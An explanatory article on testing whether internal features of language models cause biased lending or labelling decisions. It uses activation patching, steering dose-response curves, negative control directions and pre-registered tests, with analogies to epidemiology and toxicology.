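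Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) provide the most thorough recent evidence in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They compared the effects of patching a learned direction and patching the whole activation at the same place, using 14 models and 90 tasks. When they trained DAS in the usual way, to make the desired answer as likely as possible, patching the learned direction had the larger effect at most places inside the network. For one film review given to a small model, patching the direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input.

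Their explanation is that the effects of perpendicular directions approximately add up to the effect of the whole activation, so one direction can exceed the whole only if others shift the output the opposite way. In the loan example, the diagonal raises *b* by 1 and the direction perpendicular to it lowers *b* by 1, so patching both leaves *b* at 0. The usual DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it tends to select directions that overshoot. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

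This shifts the dispute from what counts as an illusion to how large an effect the network itself produces. It also shows that patching the residual stream isn't a complete safeguard, since learned directions overshoot there too. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about how much of the gap passes through F. A number that has the same value under both names can't account for any of the 8-point gap, whatever happens when a researcher changes it. Two real signals that cancel also contribute nothing to the gap together, though deleting one might create a new gap.

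The loan researcher should therefore also patch the whole activation at the place where she found F. If that changes approvals by 1 point while F alone changes them by 5, she needs to find out how the rest of the activation affects approvals before she attributes 5 points to F. The risk is smaller if she chose F because it differs between the groups rather than because patching it had a large effect. She can check her code by patching every word position of one layer at once, which must reproduce the full 8 points if the two names have the same number of tokens.

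### A known graph with chosen variables

In epidemiology, the main threat to a mediation analysis is unmeasured confounding. In the aspirin example, even when researchers randomly assign the drug, patients decide for themselves whether to take aspirin. Those who take it may be sicker to begin with, so aspirin could seem harmful even if it isn't. The indirect effect also involves an outcome nobody can observe, the health of a patient who doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

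Neither problem arises in the loan model, because the researcher can set F herself and get Y(A, F of B) by running the model again. She also knows the graph (which calculations feed into which others) from the model's code, whereas an epidemiologist has to assume a graph.

She doesn't know whether F, one direction among infinitely many in the same activation, is the right variable. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* accordingly describes its results as changes in output under controlled replacement of activations, and does not claim to have identified natural causal pathways. Lin and Liu list several assumptions that patching studies seldom state, including that there are no dormant pathways.

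The shares also depend on which direction is measured. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, changing the input moves an activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Along the original axes, the first direction accounts for 100% of the effect and the second for none. Rotating the axes by 22.5 degrees changes the shares to 121% and −21%, although the network and the total effect stay the same. Likewise, the loan researcher's figures of 62.5% and 25% apply only to the direction she called F, and a slightly different direction could give different figures.

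## Features that can change decisions but may not do so in normal use

Patching gives F a value that it takes on a real application, but steering often doesn't. If a researcher adds a large multiple of F's direction and approvals turn into refusals, she has learned that the model would respond to F at that strength, but not whether F ever reaches that strength on ordinary applications. If the values it reaches there make no difference to decisions, F can't contribute to the 8-point gap.

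### Harm at a dose nobody receives

Toxicologists draw the same distinction. Ethyl acrylate, a chemical used in paints and flavourings, caused tumours in rats and mice, and the US government listed it as a carcinogen from 1989. The National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fifteenth Edition* explains that it came off the list because the tumours appeared only when researchers delivered the chemical straight into the stomach at concentrations high enough to irritate it. Animals that inhaled it did not develop them, and people are unlikely to swallow that much for long. Chlornaphazine also came off the list, although it is a known human carcinogen, because no US residents came into contact with it. It therefore could not explain new cancer cases among them.

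The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) calls an agent that can cause cancer a hazard, and the probability of cancer at a given exposure a risk. Its *Preamble* (2019) explains that IARC lists hazards even where the risk seems low, because many people may receive small doses and the exposure of many populations is unknown. A steering experiment identifies a hazard in this sense, because it shows that a feature can change decisions. The claim that F causes the gap is about decisions the model has already made, so it also needs evidence of how active F was during those decisions.

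### Fair decisions and a potent direction

The mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers, is the clearest case of a direction that can change decisions even though there is no significant racial gap for it to explain. They built their 1,500 pairs from 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names, and varied the credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county. They asked Gemma-3-12B-IT to answer "A" for approve or "B" for deny. It approved more applicants with high credit scores, as a lender would, but approved applicants with White and Black names at almost the same rate (27.27% and 27.13%, p = 0.83). The gap between its scores for the two answers, which measures its confidence, did not vary significantly by race either.

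The name changed only 22 decisions, so the data are compatible only with gaps between about half a point in favour of Black names and three quarters of a point in favour of White ones. This rules out an 8-point gap, although a high p-value doesn't prove that there is no gap.

The average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers, but so did the activations themselves. The difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

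Tripathy and Buckmann ran the steering tests on 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names. Adding 40 times the average difference in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all 32 White-name approvals into denials. That addition is about 40% as large as the activation itself. Steering had little effect in early and late layers.

The effect was also one-sided. Pushing approved Black-name applications toward the White average changed far fewer decisions, which is some evidence against the idea that any large push makes this model refuse. Pushing denied applications in either direction rarely produced approvals. The researchers infer that the model treats the racial signal asymmetrically. But many denied applicants had poor credit scores and may have been too far from approval for any push of this size to matter, which could explain part of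 the asymmetry.

Two other models also made fair decisions while their internal differences grew. In Qwen2.5-14B the pattern was reversed, with steering most effective on applications with Black names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B steering did not reliably change decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the model put less than half of its probability on "A" and "B" combined, so steering was disrupting its ability to answer. Because steering showed opposite patterns in two models and had no reliable effect in a third, these results are weak support for any general account of how race affects lending decisions.

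Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for a race feature with sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They ranked features by how strongly they varied with the applicant's group after controlling for credit score, income and the other variables. None of the top features had anything to do with race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the dictionaries may be too small to contain it. The direction that can change decisions is therefore only an average difference between two sets of names, which may reflect more than race.

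### What a direction can do when there is no gap

A direction can't be causing an output gap on applications where no gap exists. It may still have changed some of the 22 individual decisions, and it may have an effect that another signal cancels. For example, no gap would appear if the direction lowered approvals for Black names by 3 points and the other signal raised them by 3.

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that training taught the model to suppress racial information without eliminating it. They point to the last layer, where the difference between paired activations drops from about 1,200 to about 8. That drop may mean little, because Gemma models rescale the whole activation just before computing an answer, which can shrink every difference, racial or not. The paired activations' similarity in direction, which does not depend on their length, fell slightly in the last layer.

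The same results would be expected if the direction had no effect at its normal size, in which case the model would have nothing to suppress. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from suppression, because the lowest strength tested was 5 times the average difference. Giving both copies of each application the same value along the direction would help distinguish them. If another signal had been cancelling the direction's effect, a gap should then appear between the decisions on the two copies.

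The researchers answer the objection that there is no bias to explain by arguing that fair decisions under one set of conditions may not last. Information the model retains could influence decisions after a change of prompt or further training, so they want audits to examine activations as well as outputs. They also found that changing the prompt or adding a little training could make the model's decisions unequal. This is a reasonable argument about a hazard, much like IARC's reason for listing carcinogens even when exposures are low. But those experiments measured approval rates, so they don't establish that the new gaps arose through the direction used for steering. The model could have come to use the name in the prompt in other ways.

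### Longer vectors have larger effects

Since steering had little effect in late layers, Tripathy and Buckmann asked whether the large difference there was a real signal or accumulated noise. They took the average difference from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. The difference from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal relevant to its decisions.

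The comparison did not equalize the size of the added vectors. The formula multiplies each difference by the same strength, although the late differences are much longer. How much longer depends on how fast activations grow across layers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives average activation lengths of about 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the end for a Gemma model with 46 layers. If the difference from layer 46 is four times as long as the one from layer 24, adding it at strength 10 adds a vector of the same length as adding the layer 24 difference at strength 40. The two directions could then be equally potent. Checking this would require shrinking the late difference to the length of the earlier one and repeating the test.

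Vector length also weakens their placebo test. They formed pairs from two White names or two Black names and steered with the average difference within the pairs. This changed far fewer decisions than steering with the difference between the races. But the placebo vectors were much shorter, and the researchers describe no rescaling, so the weaker effect may reflect only the shorter vectors. If they drew the names at random from a single group, averaging would cancel most of the differences and make the placebo vector short whatever the model encodes.

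### Beyond the natural range

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering still works at a natural size. They asked a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Steering vectors built from correct examples restored much of the preference for the right answer, but they were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference in activations between a correct and a shuffled prompt at the same place.

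| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Add the steering vector at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Substitute the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The percentages are shares of the effect of substituting the correct prompt's activations at that layer and all later ones. At full length, the choice of direction mattered in Llama, where other vectors of equal length had little effect or the opposite one. In Qwen, three other vectors worked better than the steering vector, with effects of 61% to 67%. The study shows that steering at 26 times the natural size, well within the range used on the mortgage applications, can succeed where a change of natural size does almost nothing. It covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common this is.

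The same researchers describe an edit that passes a stricter test. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed the model's internal representation of one written state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits. Later steps were using the edited state as they would use a real one. The closest equivalent for F would be to check whether moving it by a natural amount changes decisions on the same applications as changing the name does, because a push that makes the model refuse a different set of applicants does not reproduce the bias.

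A large artificial change to a feature may affect outputs through parts of the model that ordinary inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues showed that edits can activate dormant pathways in a network, but they had no general method for identifying the harmful cases. Similarly, saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats fed large amounts, but through conditions in rat urine that scientists don't expect in people, and the National Toxicology Program removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens.

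Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem testable by planting pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond when an edit pushed activations outside their natural range. In one task, they trained directions to change the model's choice between "he" and "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from the planted pathway. Measuring how far an edited activation lay from natural ones did not expose these cases. On this task they were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes.

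Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem when they applied ordinary steering to unmodified models. When they added average differences at strengths of up to 5, at most 0.2% of successful edits relied heavily on later units being outside their natural range. This is reassuring for moderate strengths, but the mortgage experiment used strengths of up to 40. Their test also detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each unit stayed within its natural range but the combination was unnatural.

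### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is the best-known attempt to steer social bias with SAE features. The researchers steered 29 of the millions of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, each at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge, political opinions and social bias. The tests included BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of bias.

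Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it chose "she" and commented on the history of the profession, and at 12 it began writing about elementary school teachers.

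Even within the usable range, features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 4%. But features for neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine categories. Anthropic concluded that the texts activating a feature don't reliably predict what steering it will do.

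The researchers defined the usable range by the model's accuracy on knowledge tests, not by the strengths that features reach on ordinary text, so a feature might never reach a strength of 5 on such text. The bias scores therefore measure the effects the features can have on bias, but not whether any of them contributes to the bias of the unsteered model.

Later studies found similar side effects and more variation in the effects of steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering the small model Phi-3 Mini toward refusing requests made it refuse safe ones too and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) reports that combining several steering vectors reduced social bias in three models more effectively than using single ones. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which many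 behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and some changed in the opposite direction from the one intended. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), researchers still choose the strength largely by trial and error.

### Dose and response at natural values

A dose-response curve over the values that F really takes would link what F can do to what it does. Two invented versions of the loan model might give these results on the group-A applications:

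| Value of F | Approvals in model 1 | Approvals in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (average for group A) | 60% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 60% |
| 1.1 (average for group B) | 55% | 60% |
| 2 (highest on any real application) | 49% | 60% |
| 5 | 25% | 54% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% |

Testing only F = 20 would lead to the same conclusion about both models. In model 1, moving F from its group-A average to its group-B average produces a 5-point drop, the same as in the patching experiment. In model 2 it produces no drop, so F contributes nothing to the gap. Values between 1.1 and 2 also occur naturally, but an application may reach them because of unstable income or something else unrelated to the name. Only the shift in F that the name produces can explain a gap between names.

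Results at high doses are a poor substitute for this curve. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports roughly S-shaped curves for a vector that steers models toward refusing requests. Where such a curve is flat at low doses, a feature can have a large effect at 40 times its natural size and almost none at its natural size. IARC likewise tells its working groups not to extrapolate beyond the doses in their data.

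In the mortgage experiment, if the effect grew linearly from none at a steering strength of 0 to complete at 40, a strength of 1 would flip 2.5% of approvals, or about 10 of the 409 White-name approvals. The actual net loss under Black names was 2, and with so few changed decisions the margin of error includes both 0 and 10. Steering at a strength of 1 and recording the model's confidence as well as its decisions would be more informative, because confidence can shift without crossing the approval threshold.

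The steering dose also needs a unit that is comparable across layers and models. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the same steering settings applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a small Gemma model as at layer 22, enough to make its output incoherent. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) avoided this problem by scaling the dose to the size of each model's activations. As the dose increased, the share of incorrect answers rose and fell irregularly by amounts that were small relative to the noise, and the study draws no conclusion about cause.

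Extending the curve slightly beyond the natural range would also make Tripathy and Buckmann's warning more precise. A modest change in the prompt or the applicants might create a gap if approvals begin to fall just above F's highest normal value, but the hazard is remote if they begin to fall only at 20 times that value.

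## Control tests for interventions inside a model

Editing F also disturbs the model in general, because later layers receive an activation that might never occur with a real application. That disturbance alone can narrow the gap, as it did when damage made the loan model decide at random. To find out how much of an effect comes from F, the researcher needs a second edit that disturbs the model equally but leaves its information about the applicant's group unchanged. Epidemiologists call this a negative control.

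### Deaths before the flu season

Many observational studies had found that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who didn't. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this finding on 72,527 people aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people were 0.56 times as likely to die as unvaccinated people. Before the season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent, they were 0.39 times as likely to die. The vaccine can't explain the earlier difference, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated. This bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the season, and adjusting for diagnoses in medical records did not remove it. The vaccine may still prevent deaths, but this comparison couldn't show that it does.

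Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a valid control has no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study but is open to the same biases. For F, the control edit must not change the model's representation of the applicant's group, but must otherwise disturb the model in the same way as the edit to F. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the more closely a control resembles the edit to F, the more likely it is to contain some of F.

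### Four control directions

The main controls for an edit to a direction are listed here from the least to the most strict.

| Control direction | How the loan researcher makes it | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, of equal length | She draws every entry at random and rescales the result | Any edit of this size would narrow the gap |
| Random, matched to the spread of the activations | She draws at random but favours directions in which real activations vary most | Any direction in which activations normally vary would narrow the gap |
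| Fitted to scrambled labels | She swaps the labels "A" and "B" in randomly chosen pairs and repeats the search that found F | The search would find an influential direction whatever the labels |
| Contrast within a group | She compares activations under two group-B names | Any change of name would narrow the gap |

A random direction is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to anything the model uses. It also doesn't reflect the fact that real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, as *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out. The paper proposes using the difference between two real activations instead, or between two artificial ones with the same spread. In the Qwen experiment by Shih and colleagues, the steering vector had about three times the effect of a random one. That comparison alone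 would have made the vector look special, but three other vectors they tested worked better.

The within-group contrast most closely matches the question about bias, provided the researcher rescales it. Tripathy and Buckmann used one in their mortgage experiment, but their control vectors were probably much shorter than the real ones. Two group-B names that suggest different social classes would make a useful pair, because they would also test whether F is really a class signal.

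A control direction can have the same length as the real direction but change the activation by a different amount. Projecting the direction (0.6, 0.8) out of the activation (2, 1) moves the activation by 2, while projecting out (0.8, −0.6), which also has length 1, moves it by only 1. For steering, *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) scales each control until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by about as much as the real direction does.

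### When the control contains some of the feature

Luo and colleagues tested a direction in Qwen3-14B that was meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The direction shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23. They compared this shift with three kinds of control directions, using 320 of each kind.

| Control | 95th percentile of the control effects | Controls with a larger effect than the real direction |
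|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The average effect passed the first two comparisons. It failed the third because 4 exceptions in 320 give a p-value of 5/321, or about 0.016, which is above the 0.01 limit the researchers had set.

But the four exceptions all closely resembled the real direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). A quarter of all the scrambled directions scored above 0.5. The real direction is the average of the differences within many pairs. Scrambling reverses each difference with 50% probability, and the reversed and unreversed differences rarely balance exactly, so a little of the real direction remains in the average. Everything else in the average shrinks too, so rescaling the average to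 full length makes the remaining part large again. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the remaining part and everything else shrink at the same rate.

Scrambled-label controls can still contain some of the real direction, as if some of the placebo pills in a drug trial contained the drug. Failing such a control therefore does not prove that an effect is unspecific, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the real direction. Reversing exactly half of the pairs should leave less of the real direction in the controls. Luo and colleagues did this in a further study, and three of four directions passed every comparison, but none of these results held up under a slight departure from the statistical assumptions.

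Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports clearer success. Across four models and seven behaviours, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while random, scrambled-label and equal-disturbance controls all averaged close to zero. The scrambled-label average is weak reassurance, because scrambled-label directions point away from the real one about as often as toward it, so even large effects would cancel out. Comparing the real direction's effect with those of the most extreme controls is more informative.

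### A planted cue with a known effect

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh tested controls in a setting where the cause was known. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert. This cue made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, and a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, 30 points more often.

The models then had to explain their answers, and three of the four mentioned the expert in less than 2% of explanations. The experiment had already established what drove the answers, so the internal tests checked only whether the computation behind the explanations still used the cue.

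Three kinds of internal evidence looked promising at first:

- **A few important components.** On one set of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of random components from the same layers. On another, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.
- **Copied activations.** Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Copying them from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations.
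- **A recoverable direction.** In Llama-3.2-3B, a fitted model of the cue explained 95% of the variation in how activations changed with it. Erasing the corresponding direction had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, the largest effect of any cue direction in the study.

That last effect was larger than the effect of a random direction matched to the spread of the activations in all three repetitions. But directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size. A rule fixed beforehand required this percentage to be reliably below 50%, so the result failed the test. A researcher who used only the spread-matched control would probably have reported that the explanation uses the cue.

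Erasing a direction also erases its opposite, so a scrambled direction that resembles either the real one or its opposite removes part of the cue. Some of the 61 to 76% may therefore be a real cue effect. But even if the entire 0.28% effect were specific, it would explain very little.

Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion, but only with a different edit, which replaced the activation's component along the direction with its value under another cue. Edits along scrambled-label directions reproduced 16 to 23% of the effect. However, the cue edit was about three times as large as the scrambled-label edits and twelve times as large as the spread-matched ones. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, scrambled-label edits of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65% of the effect, a range that includes the limit. This imbalance is hard to avoid in patching, because changing the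 cue barely changes the activation's component along a direction unrelated to it.

A second ambiguity is that changing the cue changed both the answer the expert recommended and whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained. The direction may have encoded this agreement rather than the recommended answer.

Eftekharizadeh chose a planted cue because its effect was strong and certain. A social bias learned in training may be weaker, spread over more of the model and not tied to particular words. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often bias features would fail, but the same controls can be used to test those features.

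### Subtracting the control

Suppose that ablating F narrows the loan model's gap from 8 points to 3, and that scrambled-label directions with edits of the same size narrow it to 5 on average. Then

effect specific to F = (8 − 3) − (8 − 5) = 2 points

The control reproduces 3 of the 5 points, or 60%, so F would fail the 50% rule. If the controls vary little, the researcher can still report that 2 points are specific to F. A gap of 3 points stands out if 100 control directions all leave gaps between 4.5 and 5.5 points, but not if their gaps range from 1 to 8.

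The subtraction is valid only if the general disturbance and the specific effect are additive. If the disturbance instead shrinks any gap to five eighths of its size, removing F without the disturbance would have narrowed the gap from 8 points to 4.8, and 3.2 points would be specific to F.

She should also check how the controls change individual decisions. A control that turns 50 approvals into refusals in each group leaves the gap at 8 points, even though it has greatly disturbed the model. *Negative controls* warns epidemiologists that opposing biases can similarly cancel out and produce a reassuring null result. It adds that an association found in the control may have its own causes. A control direction might narrow the gap through a pathway that editing F doesn't affect, and subtracting the control's effect would then understate the effect of F.

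### Fixing the test in advance

A researcher who tries 48 layers, ten strengths and three measures of bias has 1,440 versions of the experiment to choose from. As with the search for features, the best result may look impressive by luck, so she should fix the layer, strength and measure before she sees the test data. Bots and colleagues advise epidemiologists to specify in advance what they will count as a null result. For the loan model, this could be any change in the gap of less than one point.

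Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one set for developing the methods, one for settling the remaining choices and one for the final test. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to reconstruct, so the effects of the edits could not influence the choice. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an apparent effect of 0.18% on the second set, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test set, the estimate was −0.06%, and the interval included zero.

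Effects can persist on new data. Raj chose the layer and strength on validation data, froze them and then ran the final test. The average effect was 12.5 points on the validation data and 12.4 on the test data, and the two sets of effects were strongly correlated (0.945). Side effects were less predictable. Of 24 settings chosen to lower the model's accuracy on general tests by at most one percentage point, only 9 reliably kept the intended effect and stayed within that limit on new data.

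Even with held-out data, the comparison with controls is not entirely fair, because Raj tested the controls only at the layers and strengths that suited the real directions. The loan researcher could avoid this problem by using the validation data to find the best layer for each control direction separately.

### Checking the results repeatedly

Checking the results after every 100 applications and stopping once they look convincing raises the chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, that chance is 5% if the researcher looks once, but about 19% if she looks ten times and stops at the first significant result.

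In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes that researchers first state which prompts and edits their claim covers and choose a score between 0 and 1. After each run, they calculate an interval for the average score. These intervals form a confidence sequence, which means there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, so the researchers can stop testing whenever they like.

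The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible looks. The look after run *n* gets

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²)

and these shares add up to 0.05 however long the experiment lasts. The interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*) to either side of the average. After 1,000 runs this is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the corresponding interval that allows only one look.

A second version narrows faster when the scores vary little. Asiaee applied both to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, testing the claim that restoring these heads recovers at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name. The simple version needed 1,875 runs to confirm the claim, and the second needed 102. A researcher who tests many components must still correct for the number of tests.

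With only 1,000 matched pairs, the loan researcher can run them all and analyze the results once. Confidence sequences are more useful when runs take a lot of compute or when she keeps adding new applications. They don't show that F is the right variable, as Asiaee acknowledges, and even if she estimates a 5-point effect very precisely, a control edit might produce 3 of those points. To compare the two, she can run the edit to F and the control edit on the same applications, compute a confidence sequence for the difference between their effects, and stop once the interval excludes zero.

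## Whether the feature carries bias or only knowledge of gender and race

Suppose editing F narrows the loan model's gap from 8 points to 3, while control edits of the same size leave it at 8. F then has an effect of its own on decisions, but "bias feature" may still be the wrong name for it. F might be the model's general record of which group a name belongs to, and the model might use it for many tasks besides lending.

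### Recognizing a group and using it

A language model needs a good deal of knowledge about gender and race. It can legitimately use the knowledge that Maria is a woman's name to work out that "she" refers to Maria and not to her brother, but guessing from the name that Maria is the nurse and not the surgeon is a stereotype. The bank in the loan example could also use the same model legitimately, to sort past applicants by group so that auditors can compare approval rates.

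A second task like this helps to establish what F is.

| What F might be | Gap in approvals after removing F | Accuracy at sorting names by group |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the group that both tasks use | Narrows | Falls |
| A link from the group to the lending decision | Narrows | Unchanged |
| A record that only the sorting uses | Unchanged | Falls |

F causes part of the gap in the first two cases. In the first case, however, the problem is how the lending decision uses F. Deleting F would spoil the sorting that the auditors rely on, so a better repair would change how F enters the lending decision.

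Hill's specificity viewpoint is that an exposure should go with some diseases and not others. It favours the second reading when an edit narrows the gap and the sorting survives. But sorting may be the easier task, and so withstand more damage. Stronger evidence would be a double dissociation, as neuropsychologists call it, in which one edit narrows the gap without harming the sorting and another harms the sorting without narrowing the gap.

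### Stereotypes about professions in Gemma-2-9B

Zhengyang Shan and Aaron Mueller ran the most direct test of this kind in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each one. In two tasks, it labelled 400 names, once by race and once by gender, which tests recognition. In two more, it labelled 41 professions in the same two ways, which tests stereotypes, since "engineer" does not imply a race. In the fifth, it labelled each profession with a level of education, which jobs often require.

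The model recognized the race associated with 94.9% of names and the gender of 87.3%. Professions have no correct race or gender, so Shan and Mueller measured how far the labels departed from a reference distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log₂ [*P*(*c*) / *R*(*c*)]

*P*(*c*) is the share of a profession's labels that fall in category *c*, and *R*(*c*) is the reference share. The reference was equal shares for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. The gender score for "nurse" is 1 if Gemma labels it female eight times out of eight, 0.19 if six times, and 0 if four times. Race has four categories, so its highest possible score is 2.

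They chose SAE features in two ways. One was by correlation with the demographic label. The other was by estimated effect on the label that the model was about to write:

effect of *f* = log *p*(label) − log *p*(label | do(*f* = 0))

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so they approximated it from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. They took the top 100 features per layer from each ranking, and also tried the features on both lists and those on the effect list only, setting the chosen features to zero each time. The table gives the results for race and gender features chosen on the name tasks and for education features chosen on the education task.

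| Features removed | Race bias | Race accuracy on names | Gender bias | Gender accuracy on names | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.9% | | 87.3% | |
| Largest estimated effect | −34.2% | 92.9% | −6.1% | 88.0% | +75.5% |
| Highest correlation | +23.6% | 95.2% | −4.4% | 87.5% | −30.7% |
| On both lists | +96.0% | 95.1% | +0.3% | 87.5% | −5.4% |
| On the effect list only | −32.4% | 93.1% | −7.0% | 88.1% | +69.7% |

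The race results depended heavily on how Shan and Mueller chose the features to remove. Removing those with the largest estimated effect gave the most encouraging result. Bias fell by about a third, while accuracy on names fell by only 2 points, a relative loss of 2.1%. Removing the features that correlated most with race increased the bias. Removing the features on both lists almost doubled it, from 0.910 to 1.784, so Gemma was giving most professions a single race. But when they chose the features on both lists from the race-and-profession task, removing them left the bias almost unchanged, at 0.911.

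The gender result, a 6.1% reduction, may come from only three changed labels out of about 330. Nearly every profession kept its score. Three scores fell, by 0.59 for cook and 0.54 each for CEO and supervisor, and these falls account for almost the whole drop in the average across 41 professions, from 0.686 to 0.644. Each profession appeared eight times, and one differing label in eight would lower the score by 0.54. If one label was invalid, one differing label in seven would lower it by 0.59.

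On education, removing the features with the largest estimated effect made the model answer "Bachelor" for every job. Teachers, for example, went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor. Removing the correlated features spread the labels out, which brought them closer to the labour statistics on average. It also reduced the share of lawyers labelled Doctoral from 100% to 43%, with the rest split between Bachelor and Master. That looks like a loss of knowledge, since American lawyers normally need a doctoral-level law degree.

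### Features for dates and code

The features with the largest estimated effects looked unrelated to demographics. Shan and Mueller describe examples that responded to dates, numbers, programming syntax and technical writing. They infer that Gemma treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with race and gender.

A simpler explanation is that features for code and technical text respond to the format of the prompts, which were rigid lists with a dash before every label. Removing those features might then disrupt labelling in general. The model would still label most names correctly, because a name is strong evidence of race or gender. A profession is much weaker evidence, so the labels for professions would change more, and a shift toward equal shares counts as less bias. The experiment can't rule this out because none of the four feature sets was random.

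The side effects fit this explanation better for gender than for race. To check for messy formatting, Shan and Mueller used another language model to measure how surprising the output text was. This measure rose by 70.5% when they removed the effect-based features for gender and professions, but by 3.4% when they removed the race features whose removal reduced bias by a third.

They also tried Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a pronoun refers either to a person identified by occupation or to someone else. In 240 of them, the pronoun's gender conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. Removing the effect-based gender features raised Gemma's accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. This is good evidence that the edit helps outside the list format, but poor evidence that those features in particular carry the stereotype, because removing any of the other three sets raised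 accuracy to between 78% and 79%, and removing two of those sets had not reduced gender bias for professions.

When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, removing race features increased racial bias every time, so these features are not a general store of racial stereotypes.

### Whether bias and knowledge can come apart

*Case Study*, a critical assessment of research on "gender bias circuits", argues that these circuits, meaning sets of components that together produce biased behaviour, may not exist. Steering along a gender direction makes a model write more about women or men, which shows that the direction carries gender but not that it carries bias. Removing the direction lowers scores on bias tests, but it also harms tasks that need gender, such as resolving pronouns. Different methods also locate the bias in different components. *Case Study* concludes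 that bias and knowledge of gender depend on the same mechanisms, so adjusting the strength of an edit cannot reduce one without reducing the other.

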